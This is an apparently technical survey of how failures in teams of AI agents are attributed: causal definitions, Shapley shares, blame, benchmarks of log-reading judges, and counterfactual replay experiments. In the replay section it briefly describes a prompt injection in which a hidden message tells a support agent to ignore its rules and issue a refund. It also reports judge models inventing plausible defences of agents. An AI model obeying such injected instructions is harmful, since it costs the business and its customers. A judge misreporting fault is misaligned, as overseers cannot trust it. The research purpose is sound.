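- If both agents redo their steps, the probability of an overflow is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- If one agent's fault stays and the other agent redoes its step, the probability is 0.3.
- If both faults stay, the overflow is certain, so the probability is 1.

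If the investigator adds the misreading first, the probability rises from 0.09 to 0.3, an increase of 0.21. If the investigator adds it after the skipped check, the probability rises from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.7. The misreading's share is the average of these increases, 0.455. The same calculation gives the skipped check an equal share, and the two shares add up to 0.91, the full difference between 0.09 and 1.

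An investigator might instead test each step separately, leaving the other as it was. When the buying agent alone redoes its step, the probability falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The supplier's step has the same effect, so the two effects add up to 1.4, even though no change could reduce the probability by more than 1.

When both agents redo their steps, only the buying agent gets it right 21% of the time, only the supplier's agent does 21% of the time, and both do 49% of the time. Testing one step at a time counts that 49% twice, once for each agent. The Shapley value splits it equally, so each agent gets 0.21 + 0.245 = 0.455.

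Both numbers are correct. A retailer needs the 0.7 to know how much it would have gained from a second attempt by its own agent, while someone dividing a loss between the two companies needs shares that add up to the total.

With the duplicated order, testing one step at a time finds no effect, because the remaining fault still makes the overflow certain. The Shapley shares are 0.245 each if the faults recur with probability 0.3. If that probability is only about 0.046, the shares are 0.455 each, the same as in the example where both faults are needed. An investigator who had only the shares could not tell whether one good repair would be enough or useless. The one-at-a-time effects, 0.7 when both faults are needed and 0 with the duplicated order, would distinguish the two cases.

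Chance also affects what counts as a repair. Li and colleagues count a repair set as successful if the run succeeds in at least a chosen proportion of repeats. Suppose the overflow needs both faults, and the only available repair is to have an agent redo its step. Redoing either step alone prevents the overflow 70% of the time, and redoing both prevents it 91% of the time. If the investigator requires success in two-thirds of repeats, redoing either step counts as a repair. If the investigator requires 90%, both steps must be redone. Investigators should therefore report the threshold along with the repair sets.

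### What counts as normal

The freight company's agent also passes the but-for test. If it had refused to book twenty lorries, the tins would have stayed at the supplier. The warehouse manager, who could have rung to ask about the delivery, passes too, as does anyone else who might have noticed. The equations treat them just like the buying agent, though most people would not count them as causes.

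*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) narrows the set of causes by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. An investigator can call something a cause only by comparing what happened with a situation that lacks the outcome and is at least as normal. A buying agent that reads the pack size correctly is more normal than one that misreads it, so the misreading remains a cause. A freight agent that refuses a confirmed order from a regular supplier is less normal than one that accepts it, so its booking does not count as a cause. The investigator can also use the ranking to order the remaining causes, starting with those whose correction would look most normal.

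"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what is supposed to happen, and the companies may each prefer a different meaning. Using the first, the retailer might rightly say that agents are known to misread things now and then, which is why suppliers run checks. Using the second, the supplier might rightly answer that customers are supposed to send correct orders.

An experiment by Knobe and Fraser, described by Halpern and Hitchcock, suggests how people choose which contributor to call the cause. In the experiment's story, a receptionist's pens are meant for administrative assistants, but professors regularly take them too. One morning, a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The problem would not have occurred if either of them had not taken a pen. Asked to rate their agreement from −3 to 3, people gave an average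 of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the statement that the assistant did. Both groups usually took pens, so the rule about who could take them seems to have mattered more than the habit.

When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the professor scored 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. The difference was smaller than in the original experiment, and the professor's score was barely above the midpoint. When they changed the story so that the professor was allowed to take pens, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, though the assistant had done nothing different. An investigator who reads the supplier's rule about large orders may therefore judge the supplier's agent more harshly and also judge the buying agent more leniently.

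Some philosophers object to all such selection. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that nobody has the right to pick out one. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that the equations describe something objective once the variables are chosen. But they think people single out the cause of a particular event for a different purpose, such as finding a suitable place to intervene, and that norms belong in that judgement.

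Halpern concedes that someone who can choose the norms can dismiss any cause by ranking the real situation as more normal than every alternative. A company investigating its own agent would be tempted to do this. The safest course is probably to publish the equations separately from the judgement of what was normal, so that readers who reject the judgement can still use the equations.

### Which events may be changed

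Only the endogenous variables can be causes, so an investigator who puts something in the background has already excluded it. With the duplicated order, the fault in the supplier's software was part of the background. Suppose the investigator makes it a variable, D, which is 1 if the software duplicates the order. A skipped check then matters only if there is a duplicate to miss:

T = max(M, min(K, D))

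There are now two minimal repair sets, because the companies can correct the misreading together with either the skipped check or the duplication. The three faults can be added in six orders. The misreading brings about the overflow in four of them, and the skipped check and the duplication in one each, so the misreading's Shapley share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each. The supplier's combined share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the incident is the same, because its part in the failure is now listed as two faults, neither of which causes the overflow without the other. A company that expected to pay in proportion to these shares would have a reason to dispute the list of variables.

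All three faults still have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though the misreading alone would cause the overflow if the skipped check and the duplication were both corrected. The degree of responsibility reflects only the number of changes needed and doesn't identify them.

An investigator's authority over the agents also limits the list. Suppose the retailer can change only its own agent. It can still find a repair if the overflow required both faults, but not if either fault was enough, because every repair set would then include a change at the supplier. The retailer might conclude that its agent had nothing to do with the overflow, and the supplier could conclude the same about its own agent.

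Halpern and Pearl consider it an advantage that their definition depends on the model, because people who disagree about a cause can argue about which model describes the world better. That is useful if they have access to the same facts. When each company has its own log, each may also have its own model, and the definition doesn't determine which model is right.

### Causing, being at fault and being liable

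In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies of a side effect that occurs in people with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Whether the doctor was at fault depends on what the doctor knew, or should have known, about the drug and the patient.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given a set of beliefs. The investigator lists the situations that seemed possible before the action, multiplies the probability of each by the degree of responsibility the action would have in it, and adds the results. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one has the only live bullet, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

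If the supplier in the original tomato order had reason to think that only one order in a thousand contained such a mistake, skipping the check carried a degree of blame of 0.001. But if a glance at the customer's past orders would have shown that this one was ten times the usual size, and nine in ten orders like that are mistakes, the degree of blame was 0.9, based on what the supplier should have believed. The skipped check caused the overflow in the same way in both cases.

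It is hard to say whose beliefs should count when an AI agent took the action. Anthropic's investigators, for example, could not establish what Claude Mythos 5 had believed about its targets. It is easier to argue about what the company running the agent should have known, because there is evidence such as test results and earlier incidents. Even then, Chockler and Halpern's measure covers only part of what people mean by fault. They deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions that were available, both of which matter to a moral judgement.

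The law adds its own norms when deciding liability. Halpern notes that when a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, a court could treat the belt as a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but would blame the circumstances of the crash if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force. The law may also stop following a chain of causes when someone deliberately intervenes. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob drops a cigarette in it, the law counts Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he acted maliciously.

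Causal distance can have a similar effect. In an Irish case of 1877, which Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, a match set fire to a cask of rum, and the fire destroyed a ship. The loss ruined an insurance executive, who then committed suicide. His widow sued, and the court ruled that the negligent lighting of the match was not a legal cause of his death, although it passes the but-for test. Likewise, an engineer could identify an early mistake in a long chain of agents as a cause of a failure even if a court would consider it too remote.

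For the tomato order, a contract might make the customer bear the cost of any order it submits, however strange. The supplier might then owe nothing even though its agent skipped a check that would have prevented the overflow, but an engineer would still want that check repaired.

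## Experiments that attribute failure by reading the record

The definitions of cause in the previous section assume that the investigator knows the equations, which nobody has for a language model. In many attribution experiments, a reader instead goes through the log of a finished run and names the agent and step at fault. The reader may be a person or another language model, which researchers call a judge.

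The task in this form goes back to Who&When, a benchmark (a set of test problems with agreed answers) from 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as containing 184 runs in which a team of agents failed at a task. The tasks come from two older collections, GAIA and AssistantBench. A typical one asks which gyms in West Virginia are within five miles of the Mothman Museum. In 58 of the runs, the team was Magentic-One, which was designed by hand. The other 126 each used a different team, assembled by software called CaptainAgent. Human experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each run, over several rounds, until they agreed.

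In Who&When, a step is a decisive error if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. The label marks the earliest such step. This amounts to the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. In the original tomato order, correcting either fault would have been enough, so the label would go to the buying agent because it acted first. With the duplicated order, no single correction would have helped, so the run would have no decisive error.

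The Who&When paper tested three ways of prompting a judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the decisive error. In binary search, it picks the half of the log that it thinks contains the error, then repeatedly halves that section in the same way. The best method found the right step in only about 14% of runs.

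Some failures are hard for anyone to attribute to a particular agent. In one, the answer broke a requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk. The mistake surfaced at step 19, but Wang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the coordinating agent caused it at step 14 or the web-browsing agent did at step 16.

### Failures made to order

Experts' labels take a long time to produce and are difficult to check. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, instead creates its own failures by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserting an error there and letting the run continue. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure. It contains 12,326 failed runs based on 26 other benchmarks. *CatchBench* (2026) adds that the runs cover text, images and video, and that their labels give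 the kind of error as well as the agent and step. *AgenTracer* (2025) had already used planted errors, along with corrected failures, to label more than 2,000 runs.

Planting an error in a successful run gives better evidence of what caused a failure than an expert's opinion does, because the researchers know what they changed. Some doubt remains, because the run might have failed on a second attempt even without the planted error. Continuing the unaltered run several times from the same point would show how often that happens.

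Jin and colleagues tested three models from 2026 (Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) on both benchmarks. They also tested their own method, ReCast, which trains a small program on labelled failures to look for signs of error in a language model's internal activity. The table shows how often each approach ranked the labelled step first. The figures for Who&When Pro cover 1,251 of its text runs.

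| Way of reading | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, hand-built team | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| All at once, three models | 22–27% | 3–18% | 21–33% |
| Step by step, three models | 30–32% | 17–21% | 60–64% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

Models reading step by step have clearly improved on the 14% accuracy of 2025, but they still miss the labelled step in more than two-thirds of natural failures. They do at least about twice as well on planted failures.

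Part of the reason is that the runs are short. If a random guess is right 26% of the time, a typical run has only about four steps. The planted errors also suit a judge that reads step by step, because everything before the error comes from a run that worked, so the judge can usually stop at the first thing that looks wrong. In a natural failure, agents may make and correct several mistakes before the one that causes the failure, and a judge that stops at the first mistake will name the wrong step.

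The researchers also planted errors only in tasks that agents had already solved, so the judge has a fair chance of recognizing a correct step. A natural failure may involve a question that the judge couldn't answer either. It may also build up from several small errors, none of which looks serious.

A planted error can also leave traces because it comes from a different source than the surrounding text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in another benchmark, ALFAgent, the point where the written reasoning stopped helped reveal the faulty step. Small judges trained on ALFAgent's labels scored 99.7–100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added relevant reasoning after that point, the judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. Who&When Pro may have a similar flaw, though this result doesn't prove it. ReCast scored 91% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from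 the same benchmark, but only 33–45% on Who&When after training on separate data, so it would be sensible to check what it learned.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that if the labelled step tends to fall in the same part of a run, a program can score well by always guessing that part, without reading the text. The study also had trouble with failures in which an agent left something out. When there was no harmful action to label, it labelled the step at which the agent gave up. The supplier's skipped check would pose this problem, since no log entry marks when the agent should have held the order.

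### Three experts and one log

Who&When's experts had to agree on one answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated what experts would say if they didn't have to agree. They built a benchmark called MP-Bench (for "multi-perspective") from 289 runs. Magentic-One produced 169 of them, averaging 33 steps, and CaptainAgent's teams produced the other 120, averaging eight. The tasks again came from GAIA and AssistantBench.

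The researchers hired three people with five to more than ten years' experience in AI, after interviews and trial annotations. Each worked alone and reviewed every step of every run. They flagged any step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. They could flag as many steps as they liked, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what made a good strategy. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a long run and 14 on a short one, and the work took roughly 346 hours in total.

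All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that any of them flagged. Two of the three flagged another 27.8%, and the remaining 56.1% were each flagged by just one expert. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%. In one example, two experts blamed different steps because one thought the agents should have searched the web first, while the other was content for them to start by writing code.

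To test language models, the researchers ranked the steps in each run by how many experts had flagged them. They had each model read the whole log three times and ranked the steps it flagged by how often it flagged them. The score compares the two rankings. A step adds more to the score if more experts flagged it, and less if the model ranked it lower. The total is divided by the total for a perfect list, so the maximum score is 1.

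On the hand-built team's runs, six models scored between 0.29 and 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random list. On the shorter runs, they scored between 0.39 and 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on both. GPT-5.1 compared the models' explanations with the experts' and gave average marks between 6.1 and 8.3 out of 10. GPT-5.1 was one of the six models, but two other models ranked the explanations similarly.

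From these results, In and colleagues argue that language models are good enough at attribution, and that earlier scores were poor largely because the benchmarks accepted only one right answer.

### How much the single answer explains

The experts do disagree, but how much depends on how one counts. Suppose a run has 33 steps. One expert flags steps 10 and 12, and another flags steps 10 and 20. They agree on 31 of the 33 steps, or 94%, but on only one of the three steps that either of them flagged. *CatchBench* cites a benchmark whose annotators agreed 89.1% of the time about whether a step was correct. That figure may largely reflect the many steps that nobody would question, so it doesn't necessarily contradict MP-Bench's result. Some of MP-Bench's disagreement must also come from differences in strictness. An expert who flags every small slip will often flag steps that the others don't,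 even if all three would choose the same step as the most important.

The models' higher scores are weak support for the argument, because the researchers changed the scoring as well as the labels. A ranked list earns partial credit for a near miss, while a single label earns none. Scoring one set of answers both ways would be more informative. The comparison with chance is also less striking than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about two and a half times as well as a random list on MP-Bench's short runs and a little over three times as well on the long ones. In the tests by Jin's team, GPT-5.6 Luna reading step by step did about two and three times as well as chance on Who&When, with only one answer allowed. The comparison is rough because the measures and models differ, but models now beat chance on Who&When, the older benchmark, too.

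Who&When Pro is a better test because planting one error in a run gives a known right answer. Newer models that used the all-at-once method, as In and colleagues did, scored 21–33% on it, when a random guess would score 26%. A few acceptable answers may have been marked wrong, because some of the benchmark's runs have more than one, according to *DeFA* (2026), which tests another attribution method. Even so, the all-at-once method does badly where ambiguity should matter least. For judges that read step by step, ambiguity may still explain part of the gap between natural and planted errors, though natural failures are probably also harder to diagnose.

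A high score on MP-Bench also shows only that a model gives answers experts find plausible. The experts were reading the log too, and three people with the same log can make the same mistake, just as Cloudflare's engineers had good reasons to suspect an attack in November 2025 and were wrong. All three may flag a glaring error even if correcting it would not have saved the run. Who&When's labels have the same weakness. Its definition depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, but its experts used their judgement to decide this. Automatic judges usually do the same. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), Xia, Gao and colleagues say that their judge only reasons about the corrected run and doesn't carry it out.

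Some of the disagreement may not be a matter of perspective. Shown the original tomato order, one expert might flag the misread pack size and another the skipped check. Both would be right, but a benchmark with one label per run would count one of them as wrong. In and colleagues make a good case against using a single label. But which changes would have saved a run is a factual question, even if there are several such changes. The experts who argued over whether to search the web first were partly disagreeing about what a competent agent should normally do. Running the agents again could show which changes would have saved the run, but it could not settle how a competent agent should behave. *ReplayRCA* (2026) reruns the agents and scores a diagnosis by whether its repair works, though an effective repair need not correct the earliest cause.

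### Giving the judge less to read, or a map

A judge's accuracy tends to fall as the log gets longer, so several groups have tried to prepare the log before the judge reads it. Wang and colleagues built CHIEF, which turns the log into a graph. A language model divides the run into subtasks and sorts each agent's part into observations, reasoning, actions and results. It then links each step to the steps whose outputs it used.

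For every subtask, the model also writes a short test stating the goal, what the agents needed beforehand, the evidence they should have checked and what would count as success. CHIEF works backwards from the end of the run, looking first for subtasks that fail their tests, then for the agents and steps responsible. It checks the inputs to each suspicious step and attributes the failure to that step if they were sound, or follows the links upstream if they were already wrong. It also rules out any step whose error the agents later corrected.

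In the financial report described at the start, agent C copied a revenue figure wrongly and agent D analysed it. This procedure should attribute the failure to C rather than to D, whose arithmetic was sound. CHIEF uses a separate check when agents get stuck in a loop. It attributes the failure to the coordinator if the coordinator keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, and to the other agent if that agent keeps failing while the coordinator tries new approaches.

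On Who&When, CHIEF identified the right step in 52.0% of the generated teams' runs and 29.3% of the hand-built team's, compared with 13.5% and 5.2% for an all-at-once judge. Both methods were given the correct answer to the task. Without it, CHIEF's score fell to 45.6% on the generated teams and stayed the same on the hand-built team. The graph alone, without the subtask tests and the backward search, raised the judge's step accuracy to only 24.6% on the generated teams and 19.0% on the hand-built team, and it made the judge less accurate at identifying the responsible agent on the hand-built team.

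These results may overstate how well CHIEF would work on real incidents. To divide up a task, CHIEF looks up human-written solutions to similar tasks in GAIA and AssistantBench, the same collections that Who&When uses. It leaves out the solution to the task under investigation, but someone investigating a real incident would seldom have such close examples. When Jin and colleagues ran CHIEF with another model, it scored 39.8% and 24.1%, which is lower but still well above the simpler prompts. The links in CHIEF's "causal" graph are only a model's proposals, based on reading the log, about how one step led to another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent links, and that they haven't tested CHIEF on failures that build up from many small errors.

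DuoTrace, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, shortens the log instead. It learns from successful runs what ordinary steps look like. In a failed run, it scores each step by how unusual it is, with extra weight if the step is much more unusual than the one that called it. It passes the highest-scoring 20% of steps to a judge, along with the steps directly before and after each one in the chain of calls.

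Across six existing judges, the filter raised accuracy on Who&When by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the agent at fault and 7.7 for identifying the step. GPT-5 gained most, from 16.3% to 29.9% on steps. The best combination reached 50.0%, up from 41.9% without the filter. The judges also had less text to process, which saved time and money.

The filter can help only if the cause looks unusual. Zhang and colleagues say their scores guide the choice of candidates and don't establish responsibility. In the tomato order, the buying agent's message was valid in every field, and the twenty lorries might well have looked stranger than the order that brought them. The judge would then see the lorries and the steps around them, but might not see the mistake.

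### What reading is good for

Reading the record of a failed run takes little computation, so it is useful for sorting through large numbers of failures. On Who&When's longer runs, an all-at-once judge used about 22,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) per run, and CHIEF used about 55,000. FAMAS, which reruns the agents many times and looks for patterns, used about 432,000. It found the right step in 41.4% of those runs, more than CHIEF, but in only 23.8% of the shorter runs, so the extra computation isn't always worthwhile.

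One simple kind of attribution separates failures by the agent from failures caused by a badly made task. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that GPT-5.2 Codex came close to human agreement on this (a kappa of 0.833, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the model could run code as well as read. Weaker models too often blamed the task and made up plausible defences of the agent. METR's investigators saw something similar when GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. A model with this habit, if used to judge a dispute between companies, could favour whichever agent explained itself best.

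An investigator looking for candidate causes should therefore probably ask several models and keep all their answers. In and colleagues found that combining models from different developers worked better than asking one model three times. On the hand-built team's runs, the best mixture scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the best single model. Xia and colleagues also consider a single reading too unreliable for long runs, but in their experiments a vote among several judges was still inaccurate. The later judges saw the first judge's answer before giving their own, which may have made them less useful as a check. It seems safer to have each model read the log without seeing the others' answers.

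Engineers also start by reading the record after an outage, and they can misidentify the cause. Microsoft's researchers disagreed with 29% of the root-cause labels that the company's engineers had chosen. But an engineer who suspects a file or a piece of code can inspect it and then restore an older version, as Cloudflare's team did. Someone who finds a bad decision in an agent's log may have no faulty line of code to inspect, so a plausible explanation has less evidence behind it and needs testing even more.

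Attributing a failure is also easier in the benchmarks than after a real incident, because the agents take turns, which makes the order of events clear, and the judge gets one log of the whole run. Even a fairly weak judge with all three companies' logs of the tomato order might notice within seconds that a request for 100,000 tins had become an order for 100,000 trays. But somebody would have to run the supplier's agent again to find out how often it would have caught the mistake if it had done its check.

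## Experiments that re-run the incident

Suppose the supplier lets an investigator restore its agent to the moment before it accepted the tomato order, with the same instructions, messages and order records, and run it from there 20 times. In 14 of those runs, the agent compares the order with earlier ones and holds it for a person. Skipping the check in the incident was therefore partly bad luck, since the agent usually makes the check as instructed. But 20 runs give only a rough estimate of how often it does so, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

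Researchers call re-running an incident counterfactual replay. The investigator restores a recorded state, changes one thing (or nothing), runs the agents forward many times, and compares how often the failure happens with and without the change. Anthropic's investigators did this with Claude's transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether it would publish the results of its resampling experiments.

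### Redrawing one decision

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, can change a step by having the agent make the decision again, forcing a particular action, replacing what a tool returned, editing the earlier messages, or switching to a different model from that step on. The agent then makes all its later decisions afresh.

In Shah's main example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and give a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The agent went wrong at the decision, one step before the refund itself, which someone looking for the harmful action would pick. Replay can show this because the agent sometimes refuses when it makes the decision again, while rewriting the confirmation changes nothing.

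Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the failure. Suppose only the decision matters, and the agent gets it wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing the decision lowers the chance of a wrongful refund from 100% to 30%. Redrawing the harmless lookup before it has the same effect, because the agent then has to decide again. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference. In this example, it correctly picks the decision.

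The rule works less well when two faults interact. In the table, the buying agent and the supplier's agent each still repeat their fault 30% of the time, but redrawing the buying agent's step now also redraws the supplier's.

| What the agents redo | Chance of overflow, both faults needed | Chance of overflow, either fault enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| The supplier's step | 30% | 100% |
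| The buying agent's step and everything after it | 9% | 51% |
| Step the rule picks | The skipped check | The misreading |

In the original order, the rule picks the supplier's agent because it acted last, while a Who&When label would go to the buying agent. With the duplicated order, the rule picks the buying agent, but correcting that agent alone would not have prevented the overflow.

Shah therefore also estimates Shapley shares, which divide the failure among the steps. To check the estimates, Shah built an artificial run with three steps, in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The numbers were the same as in the tomato example, so the exact shares are 0.455 for each of those two steps and zero for the third. The software estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. In another artificial run, it found the one step that mattered. These tests show that the calculation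 works when the experimenter has planted the cause, but neither involved a real agent.

Redrawing is good at finding decisions that went wrong by chance, but it can miss mistakes the agent makes reliably. If the supplier's price list is so confusing that the buying agent misreads it every time, 20 redraws will produce 20 misreadings, and the step will appear to have no effect. To see that the step mattered, the investigator would have to use one of the other four changes, such as forcing the right quantity or rewording the price list in the agent's history. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a related method for teams of agents, which keeps the conversation fixed up to one agent's message, samples other messages that agent might have sent, and compares how the team does afterwards.

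### Searching for repairs

A method that changes one step at a time can't find a repair that needs two changes. Li and colleagues search for such repairs by replaying the run with different sets of messages corrected. The simplest approach is to try every set up to a given size. With ten candidate messages and sets of up to two, that means one run with no corrections, ten with one and 45 with two, or 56 in all.

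Their method, Graph-Constrained Joint Replay, saves some of this work by using a graph that shows which messages depended on which. It ignores any message that could not have affected the failure and tests each of the others alone. It then tests a pair only if the two messages came from different agents, neither influenced the other, and both affected the same later step. It skips any pair that includes a message whose correction was enough by itself, since that pair can't be minimal.

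The researchers tested the method on 90 artificial failures in a workflow where agent A gives work to B and C, and D combines their results. A third of the failures had a single fault, a third required two faults together, and a third had two faults, either of which was enough to cause the failure. The method found exactly the right repair sets in all 90 cases, with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for an exhaustive search. Correcting only one message at a time missed every case in which either fault was enough. Choosing the two messages with the highest Shapley shares solved those cases, but it took about 3,285 replays on average and selected two messages even when correcting one would do.

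Li and colleagues also ran a 24-case pilot in which real agents used a small Qwen model to do arithmetic. They corrupted the numbers that B, C or both sent to D. The method again found every repair set, with 10 calls to the model instead of 21. A language model that only read the log got none of the cases right when either fault alone was enough to cause the failure.

The researchers supplied a correct version of each message, so these experiments show which messages to correct but not how an investigator would know what they should have contained. The graph also has to be nearly complete. When the researchers hid 10% of the dependencies from the method, the share of its answers that were exactly right fell from 100% to about 55%. A real investigator could easily miss that many. For instance, agents that use up a shared allowance affect each other without any message to put in the graph.

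Even with a complete graph, the method couldn't analyze the duplicated tomato order, because the supplier's agent acted on the buying agent's order and the method doesn't test pairs in which one step influenced the other. In 30 test cases of that kind, it gave no answer. That is better than a wrong answer, but agents often pass work from one to the next, so the method leaves out many failures that an investigator would want to understand.

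### Sudden and gradual loss

A failed run can also go wrong gradually. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this by estimating an agent's chance of success at many points along a run. They studied single agents that repair software, so their results don't cover the effects agents have on each other.

Their main agent, which used the model Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It always solved 77 of them and never solved 28. The researchers studied 47 failed runs from 21 tasks that it solved sometimes, since its chance of success can't fall on a task it never solves. For each run, they rebuilt the state of the files after selected steps, had the agent continue at least eight times from each of those points, and checked the results with the task's own tests. Where the chance of success seemed to fall sharply between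 two of those points, they looked at the steps in between and ran more continuations.

The curve for a failed run starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero. In 17 of the 47 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the fall, while in the other 30 the loss was more gradual. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest fall the decisive step, a term Who&When defines differently. This step tended to come early, about 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before that step and in none of 32 from after it.

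Four language models read the same runs and named the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the decisive step. However, the decisive step is itself hard to locate. In simulations based on the measured curves, the researchers' full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Often any of several small falls in a curve could be the decisive step, and even 32 continuations give an imprecise measurement of each fall.

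A fairer test is whether the chance of success fell at all at the steps the judges named. The researchers measured it directly before and after 95 such steps and found no fall at 64 of them. With as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, they could easily have missed a small fall, but only four steps showed a fall of 0.2 or more. The judges were no better on sudden failures, where they mostly named a step after the decisive one. The two newest judges also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded, so a step can evidently look like an error without doing any harm.

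The researchers could more reliably locate the point of no return, the earliest step from which they were 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%. They found this point in each of the 47 runs, typically six steps after the decisive step. An investigator who wants to know how long somebody had to step in would find it more useful than a single bad step, especially if the chance of success fell gradually.

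These probabilities depend on the agent and on how many steps it has left. Nearly a third of the continuations ran out of steps, which may explain some of the late falls in probability. When the researchers repeated the measurements on ten runs without reducing the step limit, the decisive step moved by more than three steps in four of them. A stronger agent might also recover from a position that was hopeless for this one.

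### A repair or a lucky rerun

A changed run may succeed for reasons unrelated to the change. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested how often that happens. They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failures. They then restarted each failed task up to three times without any repair, and 6.9% of the failures turned into successes.

Successful runs also often failed when repeated. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. In total, 85 of the 162 repeats failed, even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero.

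Some of the successful reruns also left the original problem unfixed. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. In the original run, the system couldn't find the observations. On a rerun, it gave the accepted answer of 30% but stated that it had no data for those years and was relying on general patterns.

Two common repair methods did worse than blind reruns. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.3% of the failures, and adding a critic agent repaired 3.7%, again with up to three attempts. Luan and colleagues then tried a more targeted method, using a language model and fixed rules to check each step for signs of trouble, such as repeated work or an ignored constraint. The software replayed the run up to the suspicious step and gave the agent an instruction suited to the problem. This repaired 20.15% of the failures in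 one attempt. Intervening at a random step, without evidence of a problem, repaired 3.7%. Luck therefore explains only a small part of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of the instruction.

*ReplayRCA* measures luck more directly by comparing each proposed repair with a placebo. It restores the run twice, replacing the agent's action in one version and, as the placebo, repeating the original action in the other. The same agent then continues five times from each version, and the repair's score is the difference between the two success rates.

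The benchmark uses 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. When the researchers repeated the original action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best of 13 language models, Grok 4.7, proposed repairs after which 55.8% succeeded, and its score after subtracting the placebo was 51.3 percentage points. (The differences between the 13 models were too small to establish a ranking.)

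One failure shows why the placebo has to start from the same step as the repair. The shop's agent had paid a customer's refunds but failed to send the e-mail the task required. Nine models rewrote the e-mail, and for each of them at least four of five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo at that step. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the last refund instead, and none of its continuations succeeded. The placebo at that step succeeded three times out of five, so the proposed repair had made things worse, whereas without the placebo it would have seemed only to have no effect.

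For five of the 62 failures, no model could find a repair. The benchmark allows only one replacement action, but some runs contained several independent mistakes. An investigator would need to test combinations of changes for those runs. The score also doesn't measure whether a repair would prevent other failures. If an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, making it read the policy and correcting the amount both count as good repairs, though only the first is likely to help with the next customer.

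### Restoring the same run

All these experiments rely on restoring the state accurately. Luan and colleagues fed the agents their recorded inputs up to the faulty step and confirmed that the steps matched, but the same failure recurred in only 80.78% of the replays, compared with 67.97% when they restarted the whole task. In most cases, the fault came so early that they could restore only two or three steps, and the agents ran live after that. The outside world had sometimes changed too. Wikipedia answered a request in one original run but rejected the same request during the replay because it had received too many requests.

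A restored state can also be wrong in a way that is hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) demonstrated this without a language model in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. A fixed program took actions in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one version and 20% in another. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value, called a seed, that determines the entire sequence. The researchers' snapshots stored the environment but not the run's position in the sequence, so a restored run could have different tool failures from the original.

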